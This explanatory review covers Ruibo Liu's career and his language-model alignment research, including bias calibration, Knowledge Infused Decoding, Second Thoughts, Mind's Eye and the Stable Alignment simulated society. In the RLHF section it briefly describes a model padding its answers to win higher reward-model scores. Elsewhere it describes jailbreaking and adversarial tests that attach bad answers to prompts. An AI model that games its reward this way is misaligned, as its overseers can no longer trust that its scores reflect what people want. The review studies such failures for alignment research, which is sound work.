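# Ruibo Liu: career and research from Dartmouth to Google DeepMind

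## Career and collaborators: what the records show

Ruibo Liu is a computer scientist who studies how to make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, follow human values. He received his PhD from Dartmouth College in 2024 and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Much of his work looks for alternatives to having people write or grade every example a model learns from, which is slow and expensive. He has tried producing the material with other programs, such as a physics simulator or a simulation of a hundred people who comment on one another's answers.

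Other researchers have cited both ideas. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey of ways to train models with less human labour, explains Liu's simulated-society method, Stable Alignment, as an example of learning from social interaction. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), about coaching AI agents to form social ties, cites the same work. *SimLM* (2023), a study of whether language models can infer the parameters of physical systems, cites Mind's Eye, the paper in which Liu and colleagues attached a physics simulator to a language model. A citation alone is weak evidence of influence, but the survey is stronger evidence because it explains how the method works.

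### Training a language model, and aligning it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word-piece, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Since most of the text comes from the web, the model picks up the web's faults. Soroush Vosoughi, Liu's doctoral adviser, said in Dartmouth's December 2022 news article *As AI Talks, People Are Beginning to Listen* that the models end up "reflecting what they see in their training data—biases, toxicity, and all". Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave in keeping with people's intentions and values. Liu usually writes about social alignment, by which he means encouraging a model to behave in ways society approves of and discouraging other behaviour.

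The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on examples of the desired answers. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) write that this method has a weakness, because a model that has seen few bad answers in training tends to fail when a user deliberately steers it toward one. Steering a model this way is called jailbreaking.

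In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a second model, called the reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its scores instead. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model makes mistakes, and training will reinforce outputs that it wrongly scores highly. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that a model may pad its answers because long answers score well, even though the padding adds nothing people want.

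Synthetic data is training or test data that a model, simulator or other algorithm produces, rather than data collected from people or the world. Examples include conversations between simulated people and the results of a physics simulation.

### Prizes at Dartmouth

Vosoughi runs Dartmouth's Minds, Machines, and Society Group, whose news page is the fullest dated source for Liu's student years, though the group has warned since November 2024 that the news is out of date. Liu's name first appears there in April 2021. He must have been working in the group earlier, because a paper with him as first author won a prize on 4 February that year.

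*Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to measure and reduce political slant in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The paper won a prize from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which holds one of the field's large annual conferences. On his web page, Liu calls the prize "the best paper award" and adds "3 out of 9034 submissions". Dartmouth called it an Outstanding Paper Award in the category of AI for social impact.

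AAAI's announcement gives the award's official name as "Outstanding Paper Award: Special Track on AI for Social Impact". Liu did not invent the "best paper" wording, which Vosoughi's group also uses. Synced's *AAAI 2021 Best Papers Announced* (2021) reported three "Best Paper Awards" and 9,034 submissions, and AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2021 best paper winners* (2021) also counted three best papers.

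The figure "3 out of 9034" is correct as a count of the top prizes, but it probably overstates how many papers Liu's competed against. AAAI gave its two main Outstanding Paper Awards to other work, on forecasting long time series and on multi-agent learning. The special track had its own winner and honourable mention, so Liu's paper presumably competed only with other papers in that track.

Vosoughi's group published an extension of the study in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2022, and the *Washington Post* covered the original in August 2023. Liu won Dartmouth's Neukom Prize for Outstanding Graduate Research in Computational Science twice, with second prize on 27 May 2021 and first place on 2 June 2022.

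### The Microsoft summer and Knowledge Infused Decoding

In April 2021, the Minds, Machines, and Society Group announced that Liu would spend the summer as an intern at Microsoft Research. The following spring, he was first author of a paper with five Microsoft employees, presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Knowledge Infused Decoding* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) addresses a well-known problem in which a language model may learn a fact in training but still write something false when the fact is needed. The method intervenes while the model is generating text and doesn't change its training.

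A search program first fetches passages relevant to the question from 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia. Fetching five passages worked best in the tests. Software then breaks the passages into short statements of the form subject, relation, object ("Iceland, is, Nordic island country") and stores them in a tree that it can search quickly. A separate short list records the people, places and things mentioned so far. Before each new word-piece, the method looks up the items on that list in the tree, follows the links up to a set number of steps, and shifts the model's probabilities toward the words it finds.

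The shift is a small piece of reinforcement learning. If π stands for the model's original probabilities and π\* for the adjusted ones, the method looks for the π\* that maximises

J = E[(π\*/π) · r] − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Here r is larger when the model gives more probability to the words found in the tree. KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities have diverged, and β sets the penalty for that divergence. β doubles when KL reaches twice a chosen target and halves when KL falls to half of it. Without this penalty, the method could force in facts and make the sentences less readable.

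On ELI5, a collection of questions that need long answers, a fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 26.6 with Knowledge Infused Decoding and 25.4 with ordinary random sampling, on a measure of overlap with human-written answers. The method outperformed such standard ways of choosing words on all six tasks in the main test. Results against rival methods of adding knowledge were more mixed. With only a tenth of the training data, Knowledge Infused Decoding led on all four question-answering tasks. With all of the data, it led only on ELI5, and it trailed a retrieval method called RAG by 53.9 to 57.2 on MS MARCO, another set of questions.

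Even the lead on ELI5 is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues give RAG a score of 21.4 in their head-to-head comparison, but elsewhere they list 26.2 as the best published result, which they also credit to RAG. Their lead is 5.2 points over the lower score but only 0.4 over the higher one.

Better evidence for the method comes from an experiment that replaced the search program with one that fetched passages at random. RAG's score on ELI5 barely changed, from 21.4 to 21.3, which suggests that it was making little use of what it retrieved. The score for Knowledge Infused Decoding, this time with a model called BART, fell from 26.3 to 16.5, so its performance depended on retrieving relevant passages. The researchers also asked 300 people to rate samples on a seven-point scale. For factuality on ELI5, the method averaged 4.87, compared with 4.95 for human-written answers and 4.61 for ordinary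 sampling. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot detect when a source is out of date, and they tested it only in English.

The paper probably came out of the internship. Microsoft hosts the code, and the comparisons use the best published results as of October 2021, just after that summer. The last author, usually the senior researcher on a computer science project, is Ahmed Hassan Awadallah of Microsoft. But the paper lists Liu under his Dartmouth affiliation, and neither the title page nor the main text describes it as internship work.

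### Google Brain and the thesis

Liu's next internships were at Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research groups. The Minds, Machines, and Society Group announced one for the summer of 2022 and another for that autumn. The NeurIPS conference accepted his paper on editing text toward human values in September 2022, and ICLR accepted Mind's Eye in January 2023. The group described Mind's Eye as part of its "collaboration with Google". In the summer of 2023 it reported that Liu would be "continuing his journey with Google Brain", although Google had merged Brain with DeepMind a few months earlier to form Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether Liu worked for Google without a break between the autumn and the following summer.

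Liu defended his thesis on 28 February 2024. Vosoughi chaired the committee, and the other members were Diyi Yang of Stanford, Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, and Yaoqing Yang and SouYoung Jin of Dartmouth. Dartmouth's library dates the degree 9 June 2024. In December 2022, the college's news office had labelled him "Guarini '23", after its graduate school, but 2023 can only have been his expected graduation year.

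The group's announcement of Liu's thesis defence gives the wrong title, "Interpretations Allow for an Easy Cure", with a subtitle about safety problems in language models. The group had used the same title and subtitle six weeks earlier for the thesis of another student, Weicheng Ma. The library catalogues Liu's thesis as *Aligning Language Models with the Human World*. The library's record is more reliable because the library holds the thesis, and the abstract closely matches Liu's papers. Most likely someone reused Ma's January announcement as a template and forgot to change the title.

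Liu (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with the Human World*, argues that language models' problems begin with their basic training task, because learning to predict missing words in web text also teaches them the web's biases, errors and private information. He aims to bring models closer to "human knowledge and societal values" through grounded experience, as in Mind's Eye, and simulated social interaction, as in Stable Alignment. He also discusses scalable oversight, the idea that people can use capable AI models to help them supervise other AI models. The helper models may share the faults they are meant to catch, a risk that matters for all of Liu's work with machine-made data.

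### The people he worked with

The table shows where Liu's main collaborators appear in five author lists and on the thesis committee. The last two papers are successive versions of the same study.

| | Political bias (2021) | Knowledge Infused Decoding (2022) | Mind's Eye (2022) | Simulated society, July 2023 | Simulated society, ICLR 2024 | Thesis committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soroush Vosoughi | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | chair |
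| Chenyan Jia | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Jason Wei | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Ge Zhang | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Diyi Yang | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Denny Zhou | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Andrew Dai | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |

Vosoughi was Liu's most constant collaborator. He calls his field "social natural language processing", meaning the use of language models to analyse or write about social and political matters, and Liu's early subjects fall within it. Jia was second author of the political-bias paper and was at Stanford by the time she worked on the simulated-society study. Zhang joined that study from the University of Michigan. Yang had a larger formal role in it as joint corresponding author with Vosoughi, which made them responsible for the paper after publication. She later examined Liu's thesis.

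Wei, Zhou and Dai connect Liu to Google. Wei, the second author of Mind's Eye, worked with Liu on political bias well before Liu's first Google internship. He was also first author, with Zhou as last author, of a widely used 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. Zhou co-wrote Mind's Eye and later sat on Liu's committee. Dai, the last author of Mind's Eye, has since left Google DeepMind and is co-founding Elorian, which works on AI for understanding images, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026).

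Author lists show little about who did what, and one of these lists changed between versions. In July 2023 the simulated-society paper had eight authors, including Zhou and Dai. The conference version, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, has a new title and six authors, without Zhou and Dai. The conference's entry for the paper includes no explanation. Anyone who cites the study as joint work with Google DeepMind researchers should therefore specify the 2023 version.

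### At Google DeepMind

In January 2026, Liu described himself as a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had helped develop the Google language models Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma. He does not say when he joined. In July 2023 he still listed Dartmouth as his only affiliation on papers, and in late February 2024 his lab still called him a PhD candidate. Google released Gemini 1.0 between those dates, in December 2023, so he must have worked on it before he finished his doctorate, whether as an intern or an employee.

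Neither Liu's page nor his Google Research profile establishes where he works as of December 2026. His page is undated, and the newest models on it came out in early 2024. He may well have written the text that year and not updated it since. If so, its presence online in January 2026 is weak evidence of where he worked by then. The Google Research profile was still online in February 2026, but it listed only one publication, Mind's Eye, and its only description was "Moonshot AI research". That phrase refers to ambitious research with a low chance of success, and does not connect him with the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

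The records also don't show Liu's education before Dartmouth. His speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, dates from his student years and begins with his PhD. He lists no earlier degree on his own page.

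## Experiments on political bias and on editing text toward human values

The 2021 political-bias paper and *Second Thoughts*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022, both used GPT-2 medium, a model with about 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Far stronger models surpassed GPT-2 long ago, so the results are now of historical interest. In both studies, Liu's group tried to change what a model writes without collecting new human labels for its training, and the hard part was deciding who or what should judge the result.

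### Measuring political slant

Liu and colleagues opened their AAAI talk with the prompt "I'm from Massachusetts. I will vote", which GPT-2 continued with "Hillary Clinton, as…". The continuation was reasonable for a Democratic state, but the researchers objected that a state, a first name or a topic was enough to bias the text, sometimes in a direction that contradicted the prompt. After a prompt describing a woman named Amy as a Republican, GPT-2 wrote that she would "vote for Hillary".

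To measure this, Liu and colleagues varied gender, location and topic. For gender, they used 17 male and 17 female first names. For location, they sorted the 50 states into blue, red, leaning blue and leaning red by the 2016 election result. For topic, they chose keywords in seven areas, such as immigration and healthcare. They put each name, state or keyword into ten set prompts and had GPT-2 write ten continuations of each. They then scored every continuation from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) using XLNet, a separate language model they had trained to distinguish articles in liberal news outlets from those in conservative ones.

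The first measure, indirect bias, uses prompts without any party label. It compares the scores for one option, say blue states, with the scores for all the options together:

indirect bias = distance(scores for one option, scores for all options)

The distance is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to shift to match the other. It would be zero if the state in the prompt did not affect the slant.

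Direct bias uses prompts that do name a party or candidate, such as "I am a republican":

direct bias = |indirect bias with liberal prompts − indirect bias with conservative prompts|

A large value means that GPT-2 responds unevenly to the two sides' cues.

Both measures can miss bias. Indirect bias measures only differences between options, so a model that wrote equally left-wing text about every state would score zero. Direct bias would also be zero for a model that ignored the party label altogether. Scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, yet the published values run as high as 4.27, so they must be on some other scale, and only comparisons between them mean much.

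Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of indirect bias does not show which way a model leans. The 2022 journal version, *Quantifying and Alleviating Political Bias in Language Models*, addressed this limitation. It kept the same two remedies and also reported that GPT-2's text leaned mostly liberal, that the lean depended on the attribute in the prompt, and that explicit party labels affected the two sides unequally.

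### Steering GPT-2 toward neutral text

The remedies work while GPT-2 is generating text. After GPT-2 computes its probabilities for the next word-piece, the method adjusts the model's internal state in 15 small steps before the word-piece is chosen. The formula for these steps is nearly the same as the one Liu used a year later in Knowledge Infused Decoding, but with a reward for neutrality instead of one for relevant facts.

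One version calculates its reward from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are similar for words with similar uses. The researchers picked 250 words typical of liberal outlets and 250 typical of conservative ones. A candidate word gets a high reward if its embedding is far from both groups and about equally far from each.

This can't detect a slant that comes from the sentence as a whole, so the other version uses a classifier to estimate which side the most recent text belongs to. If p is the probability of the likelier side, the reward is −log p, which rises from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to its maximum of 0.69 when p is 0.5. The method averages these rewards over the last few word-pieces, with more weight on the newest.

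The judge's scores fell on all three attributes:

| | Original GPT-2 | Word embeddings | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect bias: gender | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Indirect bias: location | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Indirect bias: topic | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Direct bias: gender | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Direct bias: location | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Direct bias: topic | 1.95 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Immigration had the highest indirect bias of any topic, and the classifier cut it from 4.27 to 0.33. Word embeddings were less dependable, raising indirect bias from 0.70 to 0.93 on electoral topics and from 0.84 to 1.16 on social topics.

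The classifier had an advantage in this test because it and the judge had learned from the same collection of news articles, labelled largely by outlet. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (2025) examined existing classifiers of this kind and found that all of them tended to recognise the news source, even when trained only to predict bias. Liu's team deleted the outlets' names from the articles, but each outlet's house style remained. Some of the drop may therefore mean that GPT-2's text had stopped resembling Fox News or the *New York Times*, without necessarily becoming neutral.

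Human readers saw a much smaller change. The researchers recruited 170 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked them to rate paragraphs for bias from 1 to 7. The original text averaged 4.72 and the classifier version 4.25. The word-embedding version averaged 4.15 according to the paper's table but 4.25 according to its text. The differences from the original were statistically significant but only about half a point, and the average ratings stayed on the biased side of the midpoint.

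The evidence on fluency conflicts. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 28.7 to 62.5 with the classifier, and higher perplexity normally indicates worse writing. But the human raters found the classifier's text more readable than the original, scoring it 4.93 against 4.33. Perplexity probably rose because the researchers measured it with models trained on GPT-2's original output, so any departure from that output counted as unexpected. Even the weakest setting for gender nearly doubled perplexity, from 27.9 to 53.4, while indirect bias fell by only 0.06.

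Researchers still train models with automatic rewards for political balance. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave leading models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and had another model grade whether the paired answers used even-handed language. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, where higher is more consistent. Training raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, from 20.9% to 61.5%. The team also rewarded helpfulness, because a model can look balanced by hedging or refusing. They used different judges for training and testing, which is a stricter check than the 2021 paper's, although both judges used the same list of manipulation techniques.

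### Teaching a model to edit

In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) moved from politics to morality in general. They wanted a model to recover from what they call a poisoned context, one that already contains something objectionable, whether a user or the model put it there. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model little practice at this.

The method therefore puts the bad answer into the context. In one example, Kevin is going to the cinema with a friend. In the bad answer he hides shop-bought snacks in his bag, and in the good answer he buys snacks at the cinema. The model must turn the bad answer into the good one through a series of explicit edits.

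Nobody has to write those edits. An algorithm infers them from the two answers, using only three operations: inserting, deleting or replacing a single word-piece. Each operation has a cost, and the algorithm finds the cheapest chain by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up from smaller ones. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i word-pieces of the bad answer into the first j of the good one. Then D(i, j) is the smallest of

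- D(i−1, j) plus the cost of a deletion
- D(i, j−1) plus the cost of an insertion
- D(i−1, j−1) plus the cost of a replacement, or plus nothing if the two word-pieces already match.

If the only change needed is from "hides" to "buys", the algorithm can replace the word, or delete it and insert the new one. With weights of (1,1,1) for inserting, deleting and replacing, a replacement totals 1 and a deletion plus an insertion totals 2, so the algorithm chooses replacement. With weights of (1,1,2), both options total 2, and the algorithm could return either.

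In longer edits, the costs can change which route has the lowest total. "Quickly leaves" can become "leaves politely" by deleting "quickly" and inserting "politely" after "leaves", or by replacing both words. With costs of (1,1,2), the first route totals 2 and the second 4. With (2,1,1), the totals are 3 and 2. The researchers ran five cost settings on each pair of answers, which produced several chains per pair without extra labelling. More chains did not always help, and the best results came from two or three times the original amount of data.

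Another program translated the chains of edits into plain English, such as "deleting" or "replacing" followed by the affected words. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sequences of situation, bad answer, edits and good answer.

### Refining the edits

After this training, the model often wrote answers that were harmless but beside the point. For example, given a story about Jerry, who calls his new friends pigs, it wrote that Jerry tells them his favourite ice cream is chocolate. Liu and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning to fix this. They made negative examples by pairing each situation with a good answer to a different situation, and tried two ways of training the model on them.

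In adversarial imitation, they train a second model only on the mismatched examples and push the main model away from its choices. The objective to maximise is

J = E[−log π_adv + α · log π\*] − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Here π_adv is the probability that the second model gives to a word-piece, π\* is the probability under the refined main model, and π is the probability before refinement. The first term rewards word-pieces that are unlikely under the mismatched model. The second term, weighted by α, favours those that are likely under the main model, and the KL term again limits drift.

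In value modelling, they train a classifier to separate matching answers from mismatched ones and use its score as the reward r:

J = E[(π\*/π) · r] + λ · H

H is the entropy of the refined probabilities. It is larger when they are spread more evenly, so this term encourages the model to explore.

"Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how good an outcome is. The mismatched answers are morally acceptable, so the classifier learns to detect whether an answer fits the situation, and the reward for fitting human values comes only indirectly, through the earlier fine-tuning.

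### Results and the question of scale

The tests used three datasets. Moral Stories has 20,000 short situations, each with a moral and an immoral action. MIC has 38,000 chatbot replies labelled against moral rules of thumb, and the deontology part of ETHICS has 25,356 everyday requests with acceptable and unacceptable excuses. In the main session, 297 raters, 99 for each dataset, scored from 1 to 7 how much each edit improved the original answer's "alignment with human values". They did not know which method had produced which answer.

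| Mean alignment score | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Thoughts, value modelling | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Second Thoughts, adversarial imitation | 4.55 | 5.40 | 5.04 |
| Second Thoughts, no refinement | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
| DExperts | 4.47 | 4.68 | 4.30 |
| InstructGPT (1.3B) | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.96 |

DExperts steers a model's word choices using one model trained on good answers and another trained on bad ones. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback. The numbers in brackets are parameters in billions.

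Without the refinement stage, Second Thoughts fell behind both DExperts and InstructGPT on Moral Stories. Its alignment score dropped by more than a point, even though the refinement rewarded only relevance. Raters evidently gave low alignment scores to answers that ignored the situation, so the score partly measures whether an answer makes sense.

Liu and colleagues conclude that enlarging a model is not enough to give it proper value judgement, and that smaller models trained on well-prepared examples can do better. But their comparison with GPT-3 is uneven, and a poor test of what a larger model can do. They had trained GPT-2 on thousands of examples from the same datasets, whereas they gave GPT-3 the situation, the bad answer and a one-line instruction to make the sentence "align with morality". They kept the instructions simple on purpose, since most users won't write elaborate prompts,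 which makes the comparison a fair test of convenience.

Testing the effect of scale would require applying Second Thoughts to models of several sizes, but the team used only GPT-2 medium. In an appendix on chat data, they suggest that a larger base model might help. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 gives better evidence, because neither had special training on these datasets and InstructGPT did better on all three with over 100 times fewer parameters. Size did not make up for missing alignment training in that comparison, though it might still help a model that has that training.

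DExperts is the fairer comparison for the method itself, since it also used GPT-2 medium and the datasets' good and bad answers. The best version of Second Thoughts scored higher than DExperts by 0.38 points on Moral Stories, 0.80 on MIC and 1.27 on ETHICS.

The transfer tests partly answer the criticism of unevenness. The researchers tested models trained on one of the three datasets on two smaller ones, TruthfulQA (299 examples) and HHH, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (178 examples). After about a quarter of one pass through the Moral Stories or MIC training data, the refined models outperformed InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, and the pattern on HHH was similar. Training on ETHICS brought little benefit on HHH. When the researchers removed the edit chains and trained on plain pairs of bad and good answers, performance dropped sharply, especially early in training. The models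 therefore seem to learn something from the chains that carries over to new subjects, although the test sets are small.

The chains also let people correct the model. The model first had Kevin ask his friend to bring him a snack, which scored 2.19 for alignment. A person changed the edit so that Kevin asked his friend to eat later, the model completed the sentence, and the score rose to 4.27. In a second session with 100 raters, such corrections averaged 5.28 on Moral Stories, compared with 4.56 for correcting InstructGPT with a new instruction. Liu again used revised answers for training in Stable Alignment.

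### Whose values the raters represent

The raters were all Mechanical Turk workers living in the United States, paid about a dollar per five-minute session. In the main session, their average age was 42, they had about 16 years of education, and 48.5% identified as Democrats and 27.9% as Republicans. Their ratings can show what some American online workers approve of, which is much narrower than "human values". The survey also gave raters a definition of the value they were assessing, taken mainly from the papers behind the datasets, so they were partly judging whether an answer fitted someone else's definition.

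Liu and colleagues warn that their raters may not represent the people who would use the system, and that models will need retraining as values change. They ran a regression to see which rater traits were associated with higher scores. For the value-modelling version, each step toward the Republican end of a seven-point party scale went with a score 0.16 points lower. The difference across the whole scale is almost a full point, which is more than the method's lead over InstructGPT on Moral Stories. Raters who cared more about alignment with human values gave higher scores. The researchers suggest that liberal raters may be more familiar with such tasks, or that conservatives may be more sceptical of the exercise.

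This reply is more candid than most papers of the time, but it doesn't settle the matter. Each rater saw answers from a random mix of methods, so political differences among raters probably shifted all the scores together without changing the ranking. The published regression can't confirm this because it covers only the team's own two versions. All the traits together explained only about 14% of the variation in scores for the value-modelling version.

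The raters in this study graded finished answers, and the model had learned its values from the people who wrote and labelled the datasets. In RLHF, by contrast, raters' preferences shape the model itself. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, describe the make-up of rater groups as the dominant explanation for the left-leaning, libertarian answers that researchers often find in chat models. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found the same lean in most of them. But the measured position shifted with the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format, so a single questionnaire is weak evidence of the values a model has learned.

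## Experiments with simulated physics and simulated societies

Second Thoughts relied on moral judgements that people had already written into datasets. Liu's next two main projects used simulators instead. One was a physics engine, whose results anyone can check against known physical laws. The other was a grid of language models that commented on one another's answers, and its results can't be checked in this way.

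### Mind's Eye

When asked which of two baseballs dropped from the same height would land first, GPT-3 chose the heavier one. *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) aims to prevent such mistakes by running a simulated experiment before the model answers. A small language model turns the question into code for MuJoCo, DeepMind's physics engine. MuJoCo simulates the scene, and a program converts the outcome into a short hint, for example that both balls take the same time to land. The hint goes into the prompt with the question, so the main model needs no extra training.

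The researchers wrote a test of 39 tasks, with 100 questions each, about scenes such as collisions, falling objects and blocks sliding down slopes. The questions use comparisons ("heavier", "faster") instead of numbers, so arithmetic skill doesn't affect the score. With the hints, the largest GPT-3's average accuracy rose 27.9 points, from 24.0% to 51.9%, when the prompt contained no worked examples. With five examples, it rose 46.0 points, from 38.2% to 84.2%. The average gains across all the model sizes tested were smaller, at 18.4 points without examples and 34.2 points with five.

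When the researchers reversed the simulation results in the hints, GPT-3 scored 24.6% and 39.6%, about the same as with no hints, so the benefit depended on the hints being correct. But the test suited the method unusually well, because MuJoCo supplied both the hints and the correct answers, and the code-writing model had trained on templates for the same 39 tasks. The main results show that a language model can use a correct hint, which is a more modest achievement than reasoning about unfamiliar physics.

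### How Sandbox produces training data

For Stable Alignment, Liu and colleagues built a simulator called Sandbox, in which 100 agents occupy a 10 by 10 grid. Each agent is a language model with a memory of the questions it has answered. The researchers ran three of these societies, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 (both versions of GPT-3) and GPT-4. The 9,662 questions came from a public Anthropic dataset and were meant to be contentious or risky, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught.

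A round begins when one agent receives a question. It searches its memory for the most similar question it has answered before and drafts a new answer consistent with the old one. It then sends the draft to some of the other agents, who each rate it from 1 to 7 and explain why. The first agent revises its draft based on this feedback and stores the revision in memory, where it will constrain later answers.

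ChatGPT acts as an observer with no memory and rates the answers before and after revision for alignment and for engagement, meaning how much one would want to continue the conversation. The simulation stops when the product of the two average ratings no longer improves. By this measure, a GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters was not significantly better than one with 6.8 billion, while models that already had alignment training needed fewer rounds to reach a good score.

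The main text reports 169,000 samples in the resulting training data. An appendix lists about 42,000 for the first release and 93,800 for the second, without explaining how the three figures are related.

### The three stages of Stable Alignment

The student in the main experiments was Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It went through three stages of training on the Sandbox records:

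- **Imitation:** the model sees four answers to the same question, with different ratings, and learns to favour the best.
- **Self-critique:** it sees a question and an answer, and learns to write the kind of feedback the agents gave.
- **Realignment:** it sees a question with a bad answer attached, and learns to write feedback followed by a better answer.

Realignment resembles Second Thoughts, without the word-by-word edits. Self-critique uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other two stages minimise a loss that Liu and colleagues call contrastive preference optimization:

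J = J_best + λ Σ max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i)M, 0)

J_best is the model's loss on the highest-rated answer, and a lower loss means the model assigns the answer a higher probability. J_i is its loss on another answer to the same question, r_best and r_i are the two ratings, and the sum covers all the answers except the best. The first term alone would be supervised fine-tuning. The second adds a penalty whenever a lower-rated answer is too probable compared with the best one. M sets the gap in loss required for each point of difference in rating, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

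Here is an invented example with M = 0.1 and λ = 0.2:

| Answer | Rating | Loss | Gap required | Actual gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 1.2 | – | – | – |
| Second | 5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

Only the third answer incurs a penalty, so J = 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.24. The fourth answer is the worst, but it adds no penalty because the model already gives it a low enough probability.

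The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead averages the differences first, then replaces a negative average with zero. In the example, the differences of −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 average to zero, so there is no penalty and J is 1.20. Under that rule, answers the model already avoids can cancel the penalty for one it does not avoid.

Unlike RLHF, Stable Alignment doesn't need to keep a reward model in memory during training, because the agents' ratings are fixed beforehand. Training took about ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

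### Results and two descriptions of the judge

The main tests used 200 questions from the same Anthropic source as the Sandbox questions, with no overlap. An adversarial version attached a bad answer to each question to imitate a jailbreak. The ICLR paper reports human ratings from 1 to 10 for both versions. For TruthfulQA, the table shows the share of questions on which a model picked the true answer.

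| | Ordinary test | Adversarial test | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.30 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.34 |
| TRLX | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.53 |
| Stable Alignment without realignment | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.60 |

TRLX is an open-source version of RLHF. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and RRHF trains a model to rank answers by their ratings. Fine-tuning on good answers alone improved the adversarial score only slightly, which supports Liu's argument that a model also needs to see bad answers.

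Most of Stable Alignment's lead depends on the realignment stage. Without it, the method is level with DPO on the ordinary test and 0.35 points ahead of RRHF on the adversarial one. The adversarial test closely resembles the realignment exercise, since both present a question with a bad answer attached. The score of 8.23 is therefore good evidence that the model learned to recover from this kind of prompt, but much weaker evidence that it could resist other kinds of jailbreak. Oddly, Stable Alignment and ChatGPT both scored higher on the adversarial test than on the ordinary one. The attached answer may have made the danger so obvious that raters readily approved of a refusal.

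Stable Alignment beat RRHF in accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 on three tests of moral judgement whose topics the simulation had not covered, and by 0.15 on TruthfulQA.

Both versions of the paper give Stable Alignment 8.23 on the adversarial test, but they differ on who judged it. In the July 2023 version, Liu and colleagues state that GPT-4 was the judge. In the ICLR version, they describe the ratings as human and do not mention a change of judge. Other scores differ between the versions. In the 2023 version, Stable Alignment has 7.17 on the ordinary test, and on the adversarial test RRHF has 5.88 and ChatGPT 8.39.

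The 2023 version is also internally inconsistent. A separate table on the effect of removing parts of the method lists the full method at 7.73 on the ordinary test and 7.87 on the adversarial one. In that table, removing the realignment data lowered the adversarial score to 6.03 but the ordinary score only to 7.65. The results in both versions therefore show that realignment helps against attached bad answers, but they differ on whether it helps much with ordinary questions.

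Both versions report a separate survey of 206 people in the United States. For harmlessness, participants gave Stable Alignment 5.52 on a seven-point scale, ChatGPT 5.69, and Alpaca fine-tuned on good answers 4.25. They found Stable Alignment more engaging than ChatGPT (4.68 to 4.15), possibly because Stable Alignment rarely began its answers by saying it was an AI language model.

### Whether the model learns from a society

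Liu and colleagues compare their method to the way people pick up norms from others' reactions. A simpler explanation for the small model's improvement is that much stronger models wrote its training data. The agents and the observer were all OpenAI models, and the GPT-3 agents had 25 times as many parameters as the small model. Liu and colleagues partly accept this explanation, writing that their results seem consistent with earlier findings that supervision from a large model makes a small one safer.

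The comparison with DPO and RRHF can't distinguish between these explanations, because those methods also used Sandbox data for training. Their lower scores suggest that Stable Alignment uses the data more effectively, but don't show what makes the data valuable.

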